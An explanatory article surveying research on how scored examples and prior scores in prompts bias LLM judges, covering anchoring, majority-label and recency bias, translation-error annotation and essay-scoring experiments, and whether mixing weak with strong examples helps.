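# How in-context examples bias LLM judges, and whether to mix weak examples with strong ones

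## LLM judges and the examples in their prompts

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text. It may score an essay from 1 to 5, accept or reject a manuscript, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. LLM judges have spread because expert human graders are expensive, and it is hard to find enough of them for large evaluations. Many judge prompts include examples of other work, meant to show what good and bad look like. The choice of examples can raise or lower the grades, and it is hard to predict which.

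A study of peer review used a prompt that showed only excellent work. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assess ten articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) as a general editor and as a specialist reviewer. The reviewer prompts contained the line "To calibrate your assessment, here are abstracts from recently published, cutting edge papers", followed by abstracts of recent PNAS articles from the same field. All of these articles had been accepted by a leading journal, and the prompt included no middling or rejected papers. This is a top-only set, meaning one that draws only on high-quality work. A mixed set spans low and high quality, often with a middle level.

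Howell and colleagues' audit doesn't show whether the abstracts made the model harsher or kinder, because they did not vary the abstracts independently. They varied the author's name and university on otherwise identical manuscripts and kept the "calibrate" wording the same throughout. As they point out, that wording could shift only the baseline of the scores, not the gaps between authors that they wanted to measure. Comparing their editor and reviewer prompts doesn't isolate the effect of the abstracts either, because the role changed along with them. The editor prompts, which had no abstracts, produced a higher mean quality score (82.07 out of 100, against 72.2 for the reviewer prompts) but also more rejections, with 10% desk rejections from the editor and 6.7% rejection recommendations from the reviewer.

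### From prompt to grade

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the whole process as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the text under evaluation, $C$ is the context around it (instructions, criteria, any examples), $\oplus$ joins the two into one prompt, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation. $P_{LLM}$ is the model's probability function, which assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The formula is very general, but it shows that the examples and the judged text reach the model as a single string. Nothing in the mechanism limits the examples to explaining the scale.

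An LLM judge usually gives a score, a binary verdict or a pairwise choice. Scores use a scale such as 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, and binary verdicts are answers such as accept or reject. In a pairwise choice, the judge chooses between two texts, though some designs also allow a tie or have separate options for "both good" and "both bad". Gu and colleagues also list multiple-choice selection, which is rarer, and cite evidence that models and humans agree more closely on pairwise choices than on scores.

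Examples work through in-context learning, which doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Fine-tuning, the older way to teach a model a new task, changes those weights with labelled data. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) illustrates in-context learning with film reviews. Its prompt shows "Subpar acting" with the label Negative and "Beautiful film" with the label Positive, then gives "Amazing" and leaves the label blank. The model's probabilities for "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word are the classification. Those probabilities depend on everything earlier in the prompt, so changing the examples in effect changes the classifier, and removing them restores the original. With an LLM judge, the blank is the grade. Prompting with no examples is called zero-shot, and prompting with a few is called few-shot.

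### Scored examples, reference answers and comparison opponents

Suppose an LLM judge has to grade a pupil's explanation of why the moon has phases. Its prompt might contain three kinds of help.

A scored example is a piece of work other than the one being judged, together with its grade, such as another pupil's answer about the tides with a mark of 4 out of 5. It gives the judge information about the scale and how strict the marking is, but not about the subject itself, such as how the moon affects the tides.

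A reference answer is a model answer to the same question. The judge can check the content of a response against it, which matters most when the judge does not reliably know the answer itself. A reference answer also carries a different risk: the judge may mark down a pupil's correct explanation because its form differs from the reference.

A comparison opponent is a fixed answer, or a fixed model that produces answers, that the judge compares with each candidate. The judge records only wins and losses, not grades, so how much the results reveal depends on the opponent's strength. If the opponent beats nearly every candidate, nearly all of them have the same record and the results do little to distinguish them.

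The research literature often calls all three "anchors", even though evidence about one may not apply to another. Evidence that a weak comparison opponent separates candidates badly, for example, has little bearing on whether a weak scored example helps a judge use the lower half of its scale. The abstracts in the peer-review prompt come closest to scored examples, but the prompt indicated their quality with the words "cutting edge" instead of a score.

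### Anchoring, assimilation and contrast

In psychology, anchoring has the narrower meaning of an earlier value or example pulling a later judgment toward it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), which lists adjustment from an anchor as one of three mental shortcuts that are usually useful but lead to systematic errors. Participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. Although the wheel was irrelevant to the question, a 55-point difference between the anchors produced a 20-point difference between the estimates, a ratio of about 0.36.

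Language models show a similar effect. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models using the same ratio, significance tests, and a second measure for irrelevant numbers. The models showed anchoring on between 22% and 61% of the questions, and two reasoning models had the lowest shares. The questions asked for estimates, such as the weight of a pelican, so the result does not show how much anchoring matters when a model grades an essay.

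Grading with examples is also more complicated than the wheel of fortune, because a scored example adds both a number and a text to the prompt. The number can pull later scores toward it, which is called assimilation. The text can set a standard that shifts scores away from the example's quality, as when excellent examples make ordinary work look worse. This is called contrast, and teachers will recognise it from marking a competent essay straight after a brilliant one.

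With a top-only set the two effects push in opposite directions. Take assimilation first, in a toy case. A judge without examples gives an essay the scores 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is

$$3(0.2) + 4(0.5) + 5(0.3) = 4.1$$

If we add one example with a score of 5, and its only effect is to double the weight of "5", the weights become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. They sum to 1.3, so the new probabilities are about 0.15, 0.38 and 0.46, and the mean rises to 5.6/1.3, or about 4.31.

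Although the mean rises by only a fifth of a point, the essay's grade goes from 4 to 5 if the judge outputs only its most probable grade. A weaker essay with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would still get a 3 after the same doubling, although its mean would rise from 3.6 to about 3.73. One example can therefore move some grades by a whole point and leave others unchanged.

In the contrast case, only the example's text affects the score, not its label. The example, labeled 5, is original, exact and concise. The argument of the essay being judged looks thin by comparison, so probability moves from 5 and 4 toward 3. The mean score falls this time, even though the essay, the example and its label are the same as before.

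So a set of only top examples could inflate or deflate scores, and we can only find out which happens with a given judge by experiment. The two effects could also cancel on average while still changing individual grades, and the mean alone would not show this. The peer-review prompt had no number to repeat, so contrast is more likely there, though that is a guess.

Both effects are arguments for adding weak examples. A mixed set no longer repeats the top grade, and it shows the model what kind of text should get a low one. But weak examples can also bias the judge. A low score in the prompt may lower the scores the judge gives, and a poor text may make the next one look better by comparison.

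### Early findings on classifiers

The first careful measurements of bias from in-context examples tested models that are now old, and had them classify text rather than grade it. These measurements matter here mainly because they introduced the vocabulary.

Zhao and colleagues gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labeled film-review sentences and counted how often it then predicted Positive on a balanced test set. When one label outnumbered the other in the prompt, the predictions tilted heavily toward it, an effect called majority-label bias. Examples near the end of the prompt also had more influence than earlier ones, which is recency bias, and this could outweigh the majority label. Three Positive examples followed by one Negative produced nearly 90% Negative predictions. Reordering the same four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. Zhao and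 colleagues also proposed a correction that estimates the bias from the model's response to an empty input such as "N/A".

Example order became a research topic of its own with *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which tested all 24 orders of four examples. On film reviews, the best orders gave over 85% accuracy and the worst about 50%. Most of the failing prompts led the model to predict one label far too often. A good order for one model also did not carry over to others. One that reached 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model fell to 51.6% with the next size down.

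Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the labels in a prompt need to be correct. They replaced the correct labels with random ones across 12 models and 26 datasets, with 16 examples per prompt by default, and performance dropped by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The range of possible labels, the kind of text in the examples and the overall format mattered more. A small additional experiment is relevant to mixing weak and strong examples. When they drew the random labels in the proportions of the real data instead of equal proportions, the loss shrank from 1.9 to 1.3 points with one model and from 5.0 to 3.5 with another. This modest effect suggests that the proportions of the labels carry some information even when individual labels are wrong, and a set of only strong examples misrepresents those proportions by design.

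Newer models still have these sensitivities, though the size of the effect varies a great deal. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reordering a set of examples with replacing it, on models of up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5-nano. Accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 0.020 from reordering and 0.023 from replacement, so order mattered almost as much as content. Both figures are far smaller than the swings reported in 2021. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) tested models on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. When the prompt contained a single example, that example's label affected results in most of the models, with Mistral the exception.

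The closest thing to a top-only set in this line of work comes from *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026). Liu gave six small models eight examples that all had the same label, such as eight descriptions labeled "cat", and tested them on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or lower in every model, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. In the largest model, Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 0% when all eight examples had the misleading label, but 42% when only seven did.

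That is a striking argument for variety, but it comes from toy tasks and from base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. In one instruction-tuned model, putting the prompt in the usual chat format cut the gap between uniform and balanced labels to 18 points. Classifier studies are also one-sided evidence about judges. They count how often a model repeats a label, which is a good way to detect assimilation, but they were not designed to look for contrast.

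### Agreement and average shift

Researchers usually test whether a set of examples helps a judge by comparing the judge's grades with human grades, and they can choose from several measures.

Cohen's kappa measures the agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. It equals $(p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each grade. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the rate expected by chance.

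Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) adapts this to ordered scales by penalising each disagreement in proportion to the square of its size. If the human gave a 5, a judge's score of 2 incurs nine times the penalty of a score of 4.

Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the items in the same order, regardless of the grades they gave. Spearman's version is 1 when the two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Lu and colleagues used it to compare how two sizes of GPT-3 ranked the 24 example orders and found almost no correlation (0.05).

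None of these is a measure of average shift, the amount by which a judge's grades rise or fall overall. Suppose a human gives three essays grades of 2, 3 and 4. The table shows two possible judges.

| Judge's grades | Average shift | Spearman | Cohen's kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | +1 | 1 | −0.29 | 0.57 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The judge in the first row scores the essays one point too high but ranks them perfectly. The judge in the second row gets the average exactly right, but its scores are useless. Uniform inflation does no harm when the goal is to pick the best essay, but with a pass mark it may let through pupils who should have failed.

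*BiasICL* (2025), which studies models that classify images, defines majority-label bias solely as the change in the average prediction as the share of positive examples in the prompt changes. That is a sensible definition, but it doesn't measure whether the model can still tell good items from bad ones. Zhao and colleagues found a case where GPT-3 still could. One of their film-review prompts pushed it so far toward Positive that many negative reviews passed the usual cutoff, a probability of 0.5. A cutoff of 0.68, applied to the same probabilities, would have classified 94% of the reviews correctly.

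## How a single number in the prompt pulls scores toward it

Moving the cutoff corrects for a judge whose scores are all too high or all too low, but it doesn't help when a judge gives almost every text the same score. In 2023, a Google-led team made a model do this by adding one example to its prompt.

### The score of 79

*The Devil is in the Errors* (Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how well language models grade machine translation. Most of the tests used two sizes of Google's PaLM-2, the smaller Bison and the larger Unicorn. The models received a sentence and its translation, sometimes with a human reference translation, and had to score the translation on a continuous scale from 0 ("No meaning preserved") to 100 ("Perfect meaning and grammar"). Without examples in the prompt, nearly all their scores were one of a few values, such as 0, 50, 90 and 95.

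The team then added translations that people had already scored. Because badly chosen examples can be worse than none, they drew 100 different sets for each number of examples and measured how well the judge's scores correlated with human scores with each set. They also compared uniform sampling, which gives every translation in the pool the same chance of being picked, with stratified sampling, which divides the pool into score ranges and draws from each, so it produces mixed sets.

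Fernandes and colleagues found that adding examples almost never improved on the zero-shot prompt, however they chose the examples. To see why, they plotted the judge's scores over the whole test set for particular prompts with one or two examples. The scores in the examples heavily biased the output. Bison never gave a 79 in the zero-shot setting, but when the prompt included a single example with that score, 79 began to dominate its output. They suspect that the model overfits to the specific scores it sees instead of learning the wider task.

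This result is useful because Bison never otherwise gave the score used in the example. If the example had conveyed only a sense of quality, Bison should have given more of its usual scores in that region. It repeated the example's score instead, which looks like copying the numeral.

Copying of this kind need not shift the average, but a judge that gives every translation a 79 can no longer tell them apart.

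The result also counts against the simplest argument for mixing, because the stratified sets had a spread of scores and still didn't help. But the team did not compare mixed sets with top-only sets, so mixed sets could still be better. PaLM-2 usually did best on this task with no examples.

### Marking errors instead of giving a score

Fernandes and colleagues got better results when they stopped asking the model for a score. Professional translation graders often use a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which they highlight each error and label its type and severity. The team's AutoMQM prompt has the model do the same, and a fixed formula then turns the errors into a score. Most major errors add 5 points and most minor ones add 1, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). A translation with one badly mistranslated phrase and two awkward ones would get 5 + 1 + 1 = 7.

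When the models annotated errors, by contrast, correlation with human scores rose with up to four examples and then levelled off, and most example sets came within 0.05 of the best sets' correlation. With reference translations in the prompt, Unicorn's correlation rose from 0.401 for direct scoring to 0.432 for error annotation in English to German, and from 0.349 to 0.442 in Chinese to English. Bison's correlation rose for one language pair and fell for the other. These comparisons slightly favour error annotation because they use its best-performing example sets.

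The scores most likely stay steady because the examples no longer contain a total to copy. They contain labeled phrases, and a phrase from one translation rarely appears in the translation of a different sentence. The final score also adds up several small decisions, so one copied label changes it by one or five points instead of replacing it.

But two other differences make the comparison harder to interpret. Without examples, PaLM-2's annotations were uninformative or hard to parse, so the examples were needed to show the format, which wasn't necessary for the scoring prompt. The team also kept only annotation sets that had at least three errors of at least two types, and whose counts of major and minor errors differed by no more than two. Some of the robustness may therefore come from balanced examples, which would support mixing.

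Stating an error count in the prompt can also shift how many errors a judge reports. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages, with an exact error count stated in the prompt for each. The stated count was two too low in one condition and two too high in another. Between these conditions, the counts reported by the GPT and Claude models rose by 3.28 to 3.74 errors, while those reported by the two Gemini models changed by about 0.2 or less. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o reached the stated total of six by listing one real error and five false ones. These prompts made a direct claim about the passage, so some of the effect may come from the models following what they were told. Examples that merely contain many errors could have a weaker effect.

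### Newer models on the same task

Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One*, found a kind of example that does help with direct scoring. When their judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded a translation, its prompt included rated translations of the same sentence by other systems, which are much like scored reference answers. In the control condition, the examples were shuffled so that most were for other sentences. Same-sentence examples raised the judge's accuracy at ranking pairs of translations from 52.3% to 56.8% for English to German, and from 49.3% to 55.9% for Chinese to English. This qualifies the 2023 finding but doesn't overturn it, because the control used shuffled examples, whereas the earlier study's control used none. The gain therefore doesn't show that ordinary examples are better than no examples.

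The same method helped error annotation even more, and copying explains only part of the gain. Finkelstein and colleagues built a "Parrot" program that marked every phrase the examples had marked as wrong. They compared it with the judge by F1, which combines the share of marked text that is wrong with the share of wrong text that gets marked. For English to German, the Parrot scored 27.6 out of 100 and the judge scored 45.7. Error annotation also ranked translations better than direct scoring did. They suggest this may be because language models are better at producing text than numbers.

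*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the quality of the annotations matters. GPT-5.2 marked errors in translations from English to Russian. Unlike PaLM-2, it could do this without examples, with an F1 of 39.3. Two examples that several experts had annotated together, chosen to cover most error types and severities, raised this to 44.8, close to the 45.5 at which experts agree with one another. But examples from a public translation competition lowered it from 39.3 to 37.0. The competition's annotations covered only 12.3% of the errors that the paper's experts marked. Examples with so many unmarked errors may well teach a judge that flawed translations have few errors.

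They also found that single examples gave less stable results than sets of two or more. But they did not test 0-to-100 scoring with examples, so it is unknown whether an unusual number like 79 would dominate a newer judge's scores.

Newer judges are still sensitive to numerals in other ways. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used no examples and changed only the ends of the scale. When GPT-5-mini graded chatbot answers from 0.74 to 1.48 instead of 0 to 5, its average fell from 97.4 to 89.9 after conversion to a common 0-to-100 scale. On a scale from 6 to 7, an average of 16.0% of scores across six benchmarks moved by more than 10 points relative to the 0-to-5 scale, compared with 81.5% on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. A preference for round numbers could explain the difference. If a judge gives top work a 7 when the maximum is 7.2, the score converts to 80 instead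 of 100.

### An earlier score for the same text

The largest experiment on numbers in judge prompts, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of a previous score rather than examples. Many systems have a model revise a text until a judge accepts it, and the prompt for each new judgment may still contain the previous score. The experiment used 20 fixed texts, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, which GPT-5.2 wrote to be "competent but not exceptional". Eight other models graded them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for acceptance.

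The experiment had three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained the task, the text and the marking criteria. The second added a note that the text was a revision, and the third also added an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers drew this score at random from 0 to 3.99, because a text with a 4 would already have passed. The score was therefore unrelated to the text's quality, but nothing in the prompt indicated this. The researchers made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, condition and four temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is). Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 returned usable scores.

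The table compares the third condition with the first. Cohen's *d* is the change in the mean divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Model | Change in mean score | 95% interval | Cohen's *d* | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
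| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Scores fell in seven of the eight models. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, whose interval includes zero, and Llama-3.3-70B's scores barely moved either. Size doesn't explain the differences between models, since the smallest Llama model had the largest *d*. Averaged over the models, scores fell by only 0.05 for code review but by 0.28 to 0.34 for the other three kinds of text.

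Kapetanovic and colleagues found that scores fell even when they had room to rise. Across the 60 combinations of model and text whose baseline mean was at least 3 and below 4.5, the average drop was 0.23. A more serious limit than the scale's ceiling is that every prior score was below 4, so the experiment can't show whether a prior score of 5 would raise a judgment.

It also doesn't fully isolate the numeral, as Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge. The attempt number appeared with the prior score, and separating the two would require a matching prompt with an irrelevant number.

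### A step or a slope

The team then tested GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing text where it had shown a strong effect. They set the temperature to 0, so that the model almost always writes its most probable token, and collected 100 scores each with no metadata, with only the revision note, and with prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. The mean was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a prior score. The revision note alone accounts for about 0.20 of the 0.64-point drop.

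Token probabilities are also available for GPT-4.1. With no metadata, the score digit was "5" with probability 0.926 and "4" with probability 0.074. With a prior score, "4" had a probability of 1.000 to three decimal places. *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) takes the mean weighted by these probabilities as the judge's score. That mean is 4(0.074) + 5(0.926) = 4.93 without metadata and 4.00 with a prior score. The observed means are a little higher in both cases. Without metadata, this is because the 7% chance of a "4" never shows up in the output at temperature 0. With a prior score, it is because a score that begins with "4" can still be a 4.5.

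GPT-4.1's probabilities shifted only between neighbouring digits. Even when the prior score was 1.0, the probabilities of the low digits stayed at essentially zero. The model became one grade stricter rather than copying the number, unlike PaLM-2, which repeated the 79 in its prompt exactly.

On this text, a prior score of 3.9 had the same effect on the digit probabilities as a 1.0, so the effect depended on the presence of the metadata rather than the value of the score. Kapetanovic and colleagues call this pattern "threshold-like" and found a weaker version of it in Llama-3.2-3B. Two larger Llama models hardly reacted in the same test, so we can't tell from them whether the effect is threshold-like.

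On a different text, a summary, GPT-4.1's scores instead rose gradually with the prior score, by an average of 0.267 points for each extra point. A straight line with that slope gives a new score of about 3.4 after a prior score of 1.0 and 4.2 after a 3.9, compared with a mean of 4.25 without metadata. Low prior scores therefore caused most of the distortion here, and a high one had almost no effect. With only one text of each kind, it's too early to conclude that the effect is generally a step.

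### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

The team tested two remedies on the same summary. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge works through each criterion before giving a score. The other was a warning to disregard prior scores and revision metadata. A prior score lowered the mean by 0.43 with the ordinary prompt, 0.63 with chain of thought and 0.46 with the warning.

The warning flattened the slope almost to zero, so the value of the prior score stopped mattering, but including a prior score still lowered the scores. When the team added the warning, scores given with a prior score present rose from 3.82 to 4.04. Scores given without metadata also rose, from 4.25 to 4.50, so the gap between the two conditions didn't shrink.

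The warning worked better on a task with labels instead of numbers, in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three compliance classes. A wrong earlier label in the prompt also pulled the judge toward it, and accuracy on 219 messages fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label.

Lou and Sun (2024) had already found the same problem with forecasting questions in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. GPT-4 and GPT-4o followed an "expert" prediction closely, and chain of thought, reflection and instructions to ignore the prediction all failed to stop them. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that the safest remedy for prior scores is to leave them out of the prompt. This isn't possible with scored examples, because their purpose is to show a grade.

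### Numerals in scored examples

Kapetanovic and colleagues used prior scores of the text being judged, not scored examples of other work. A judge that trusts a low prior score has some reason to lower its own, just as a human marker might after hearing that a colleague gave the essay a 2. The score on an example describes a different text, so it may well influence the judge less.

But the 79 came from an example of a different translation, and it still dominated the scores. The problem also occurs outside translation. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with a judge of financial advice whose scores for unrelated responses shifted after one example of a 4-point response was added to its prompt. The paper goes on to study scores attached to reference answers.

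Part of a scored example's effect may therefore come from its numeral and not from the quality of the work. This makes example sets harder to compare, because replacing a set of only top-scoring examples with a mixed one changes both the texts and the grades. If the judge's scores then fall, the cause might be the weak writing or only the smaller number of 5s in the prompt. Keeping the same texts and changing only their grades would separate the two effects. When there are several examples, the last numeral could also carry extra weight because of recency bias, which researchers have also examined in essay scoring.

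If numerals do pull scores, showing a spread of grades might balance the pull, and Lou and Sun have some evidence for this. They gave GPT-4 a low and a high expert prediction together. On eight of twelve questions, the answer GPT-4 had given without predictions lay between the two, and its new answer was very close to that original. On one of these, it answered 68 with no prediction and 68.5 with both, although a single prediction had moved its answer to about 61 or 76 even with chain of thought. On the other four questions, its new answers were well away from the originals.

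By that logic, examples graded 1 and 5 would bracket nearly every text, while examples graded 4 and 5 would leave most ordinary work outside the range. But a judge has to tell many texts apart, which forecasting a single number doesn't require. In the 2023 translation study, PaLM-2 graded no better with stratified sets of examples, which had grades from across the scale, than with no examples.

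## Essay scoring with every combination of high, medium and low examples

Majority-label bias and recency bias are hard to tell apart in an ordinary example set. If a set has two excellent essays and one poor one, most orders end on an excellent essay. A judge that then gives high grades could be reacting to the number of excellent essays or to the last one. Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, separated the two by testing every ordered combination of up to three examples graded high, medium or low. The design is close to exhaustive, but the models are now old, so the numbers are only of historical interest.

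The essays came from TOEFL11, a collection of 12,100 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. Experts had graded each essay high, medium or low. Yoshida took three essays of each grade for each of the collection's eight essay questions, 72 in all. The judges were three versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from June 2023, November 2023 and January 2024. They scored the essays on a 5-point rubric at temperature 0.

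Three grades give 3 possible patterns of one example, 9 ordered patterns of two and 27 of three. Yoshida filled each of these 39 patterns three times with randomly drawn essays, making 117 prompts, and added one zero-shot prompt. The total is 119 in the abstract but 118 in the methods section. The paper's 50,976 ratings match the second figure (118 prompts × 72 essays × 6 models).

Because TOEFL11 has grades but no rubric scores, Yoshida had to choose the scores shown with the examples, and used 4 for high, 3 for medium and 2 for low. In a trial with the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, one of the six judges, these numbers had given better agreement with the experts than 5, 3 and 1 or 4.5, 3 and 1.5. So even the "high" examples didn't have the top score, and the numbers suited that judge in particular.

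### Separating the count from the last grade

Yoshida fitted this regression to the results of the three-example prompts:

$$\frac{\text{Score}}{5} = \alpha + \beta_{H_n}H_n + \beta_{M_n}M_n + \beta_{L_n}L_n + \beta_{H_l}H_l + \beta_{M_l}M_l + \beta_{L_l}L_l$$

$H_n$, $M_n$ and $L_n$ are the numbers of high, medium and low examples in the prompt, so their coefficients measure majority-label bias. $H_l$ is 1 if the last example is high and 0 otherwise, and $M_l$ and $L_l$ work the same way for medium and low. The coefficients of $H_l$, $M_l$ and $L_l$ measure recency bias. Yoshida fitted the equation separately for every essay and model, then averaged each model's coefficients over the 72 essays.

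The published coefficients are not in points, because Yoshida first rescaled all six variables to a standard deviation of 1. Converting them back is simple. Each grade comes last in a third of the prompts, so the original standard deviation of $H_l$ is $\sqrt{1/3 \times 2/3}$, or about 0.471. For the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the coefficient is 0.0123 for a high last example and −0.0136 for a low one. Ending on a high example instead of a low one therefore changes the score by

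$$5 \times \frac{0.0123 + 0.0136}{0.471} \approx 0.27 \text{ points}$$

This conversion uses two coefficients because only the difference between them is meaningful. Every set has exactly one last example, so the three indicators always sum to one and none of them can change alone. The conversion also keeps the numbers of high, medium and low examples fixed, so the 0.27 points are the difference between two orders of the same mix, such as low-medium-high and high-medium-low. The regression adds the effects together, which assumes that the last example matters equally whatever came before it.

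The same method works for the counts, which have a standard deviation of about 0.816. The table gives the results for all six versions in points on the 5-point scale.

| Judge | Last example high instead of low | One earlier low example replaced by a high one | Three high examples instead of three low ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | +0.27 | +0.01 | +0.30 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.35 |
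| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | +0.38 | −0.06 | +0.18 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

In GPT-3.5, the last example's grade affected scores far more than the number of examples at each grade. Reordering the examples changed scores by 0.27 to 0.38 points. If scores are whole numbers and move by at most one point, about a third of the essays get a different score as a result. GPT-4's scores hardly changed. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar pattern for majority-label bias in film-review classification, where larger and instruction-tuned models relied less on the most common label.

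The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 showed both assimilation and contrast. Its scores moved toward the grade of the last example, but also rose when the set contained more low examples. In five of the six versions, three high examples gave higher scores than three low ones, so assimilation usually outweighed contrast, mainly because an all-high set has to end on a high example.

### Agreement with the human grades

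Higher scores can be better or worse, depending on how harsh the judge was to begin with. Yoshida therefore converted the judges' scores to three levels (above 3, exactly 3 and below 3) and ran a second regression with QWK in place of the score. The coefficients give QWK estimates for top-only sets and mixed sets, which in this table have one example of each grade.

| Judge | All-high minus all-low | Mixed set ending on high, minus all-high | Mixed set ending on low, minus all-low |
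|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | −0.18 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | +0.06 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

These estimates are stronger evidence against all-high sets than for mixing. A mixed set did better than an all-high set in five of the six versions, though most of the gains were small, and better than an all-low set in only one. The estimated best combination was three low examples for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and two medium examples followed by a high one for the two later versions.

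The regression can't show whether variety helps, because it only adds up the effects of single examples and has no term for any benefit of seeing all three grades together. The grades of the examples also left much of the variation in QWK unexplained, accounting for 52% of it in the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 8% to 33% in the others. The particular essays in each draw probably matter too, and Yoshida had only three draws per pattern.

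Adding examples to the prompt didn't always help. The two later versions of GPT-3.5 did better with most example sets than with none, and with some sets they beat the November 2023 version of GPT-4. But the January 2024 version of GPT-4 did best with no examples. The oldest version of GPT-4 was the steadiest judge and had the highest average QWK.

Yoshida has a plausible explanation for the differences within GPT-3.5. Without examples, the June version scored essays too high and the November version scored them too low. Ending the examples with a low-scoring essay pulled scores down, which corrected the June version and made the November version worse. Yoshida admits that this doesn't explain everything. The January 2024 version gave too many medium scores without examples. Ending with a medium-scoring essay reduced its agreement with the experts, as the explanation predicts, but including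 more medium-scoring essays increased it.

If the explanation is right, the best last example depends on the essays as well as the judge. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) measured how harshly several open models score essays without examples. With full rubric descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B scored one collection of school essays only 0.05 points below the human graders on a 6-point scale. On essays by English learners, which it scored separately for grammar, vocabulary and four other traits, it was 0.83 points too low on a 5-point scale. A last example that corrects its scores on the learners' essays could make its scores on the school essays less accurate.

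Newer models still change in harshness from one version to the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared twelve judges on 2,377 essays and found that all five version changes shifted the scores, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 prompt designs with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The best design differed between models and between the three universities that supplied the essays. Neither paper varied scored examples, but their results make it unlikely that one mix of high, medium and low examples is best for every judge.

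### A mixed set still has to end on something

One high, one medium and one low example can go in six orders, two of which end on each grade. In all three GPT-3.5 versions Yoshida tested, the orders ending on the low essay gave the lowest scores, so even a tidy order such as high, medium, low can affect the scores. *Beyond Agreement* (2024), which also used TOEFL11, used that order in its few-shot prompt, directly before the essay to be scored.

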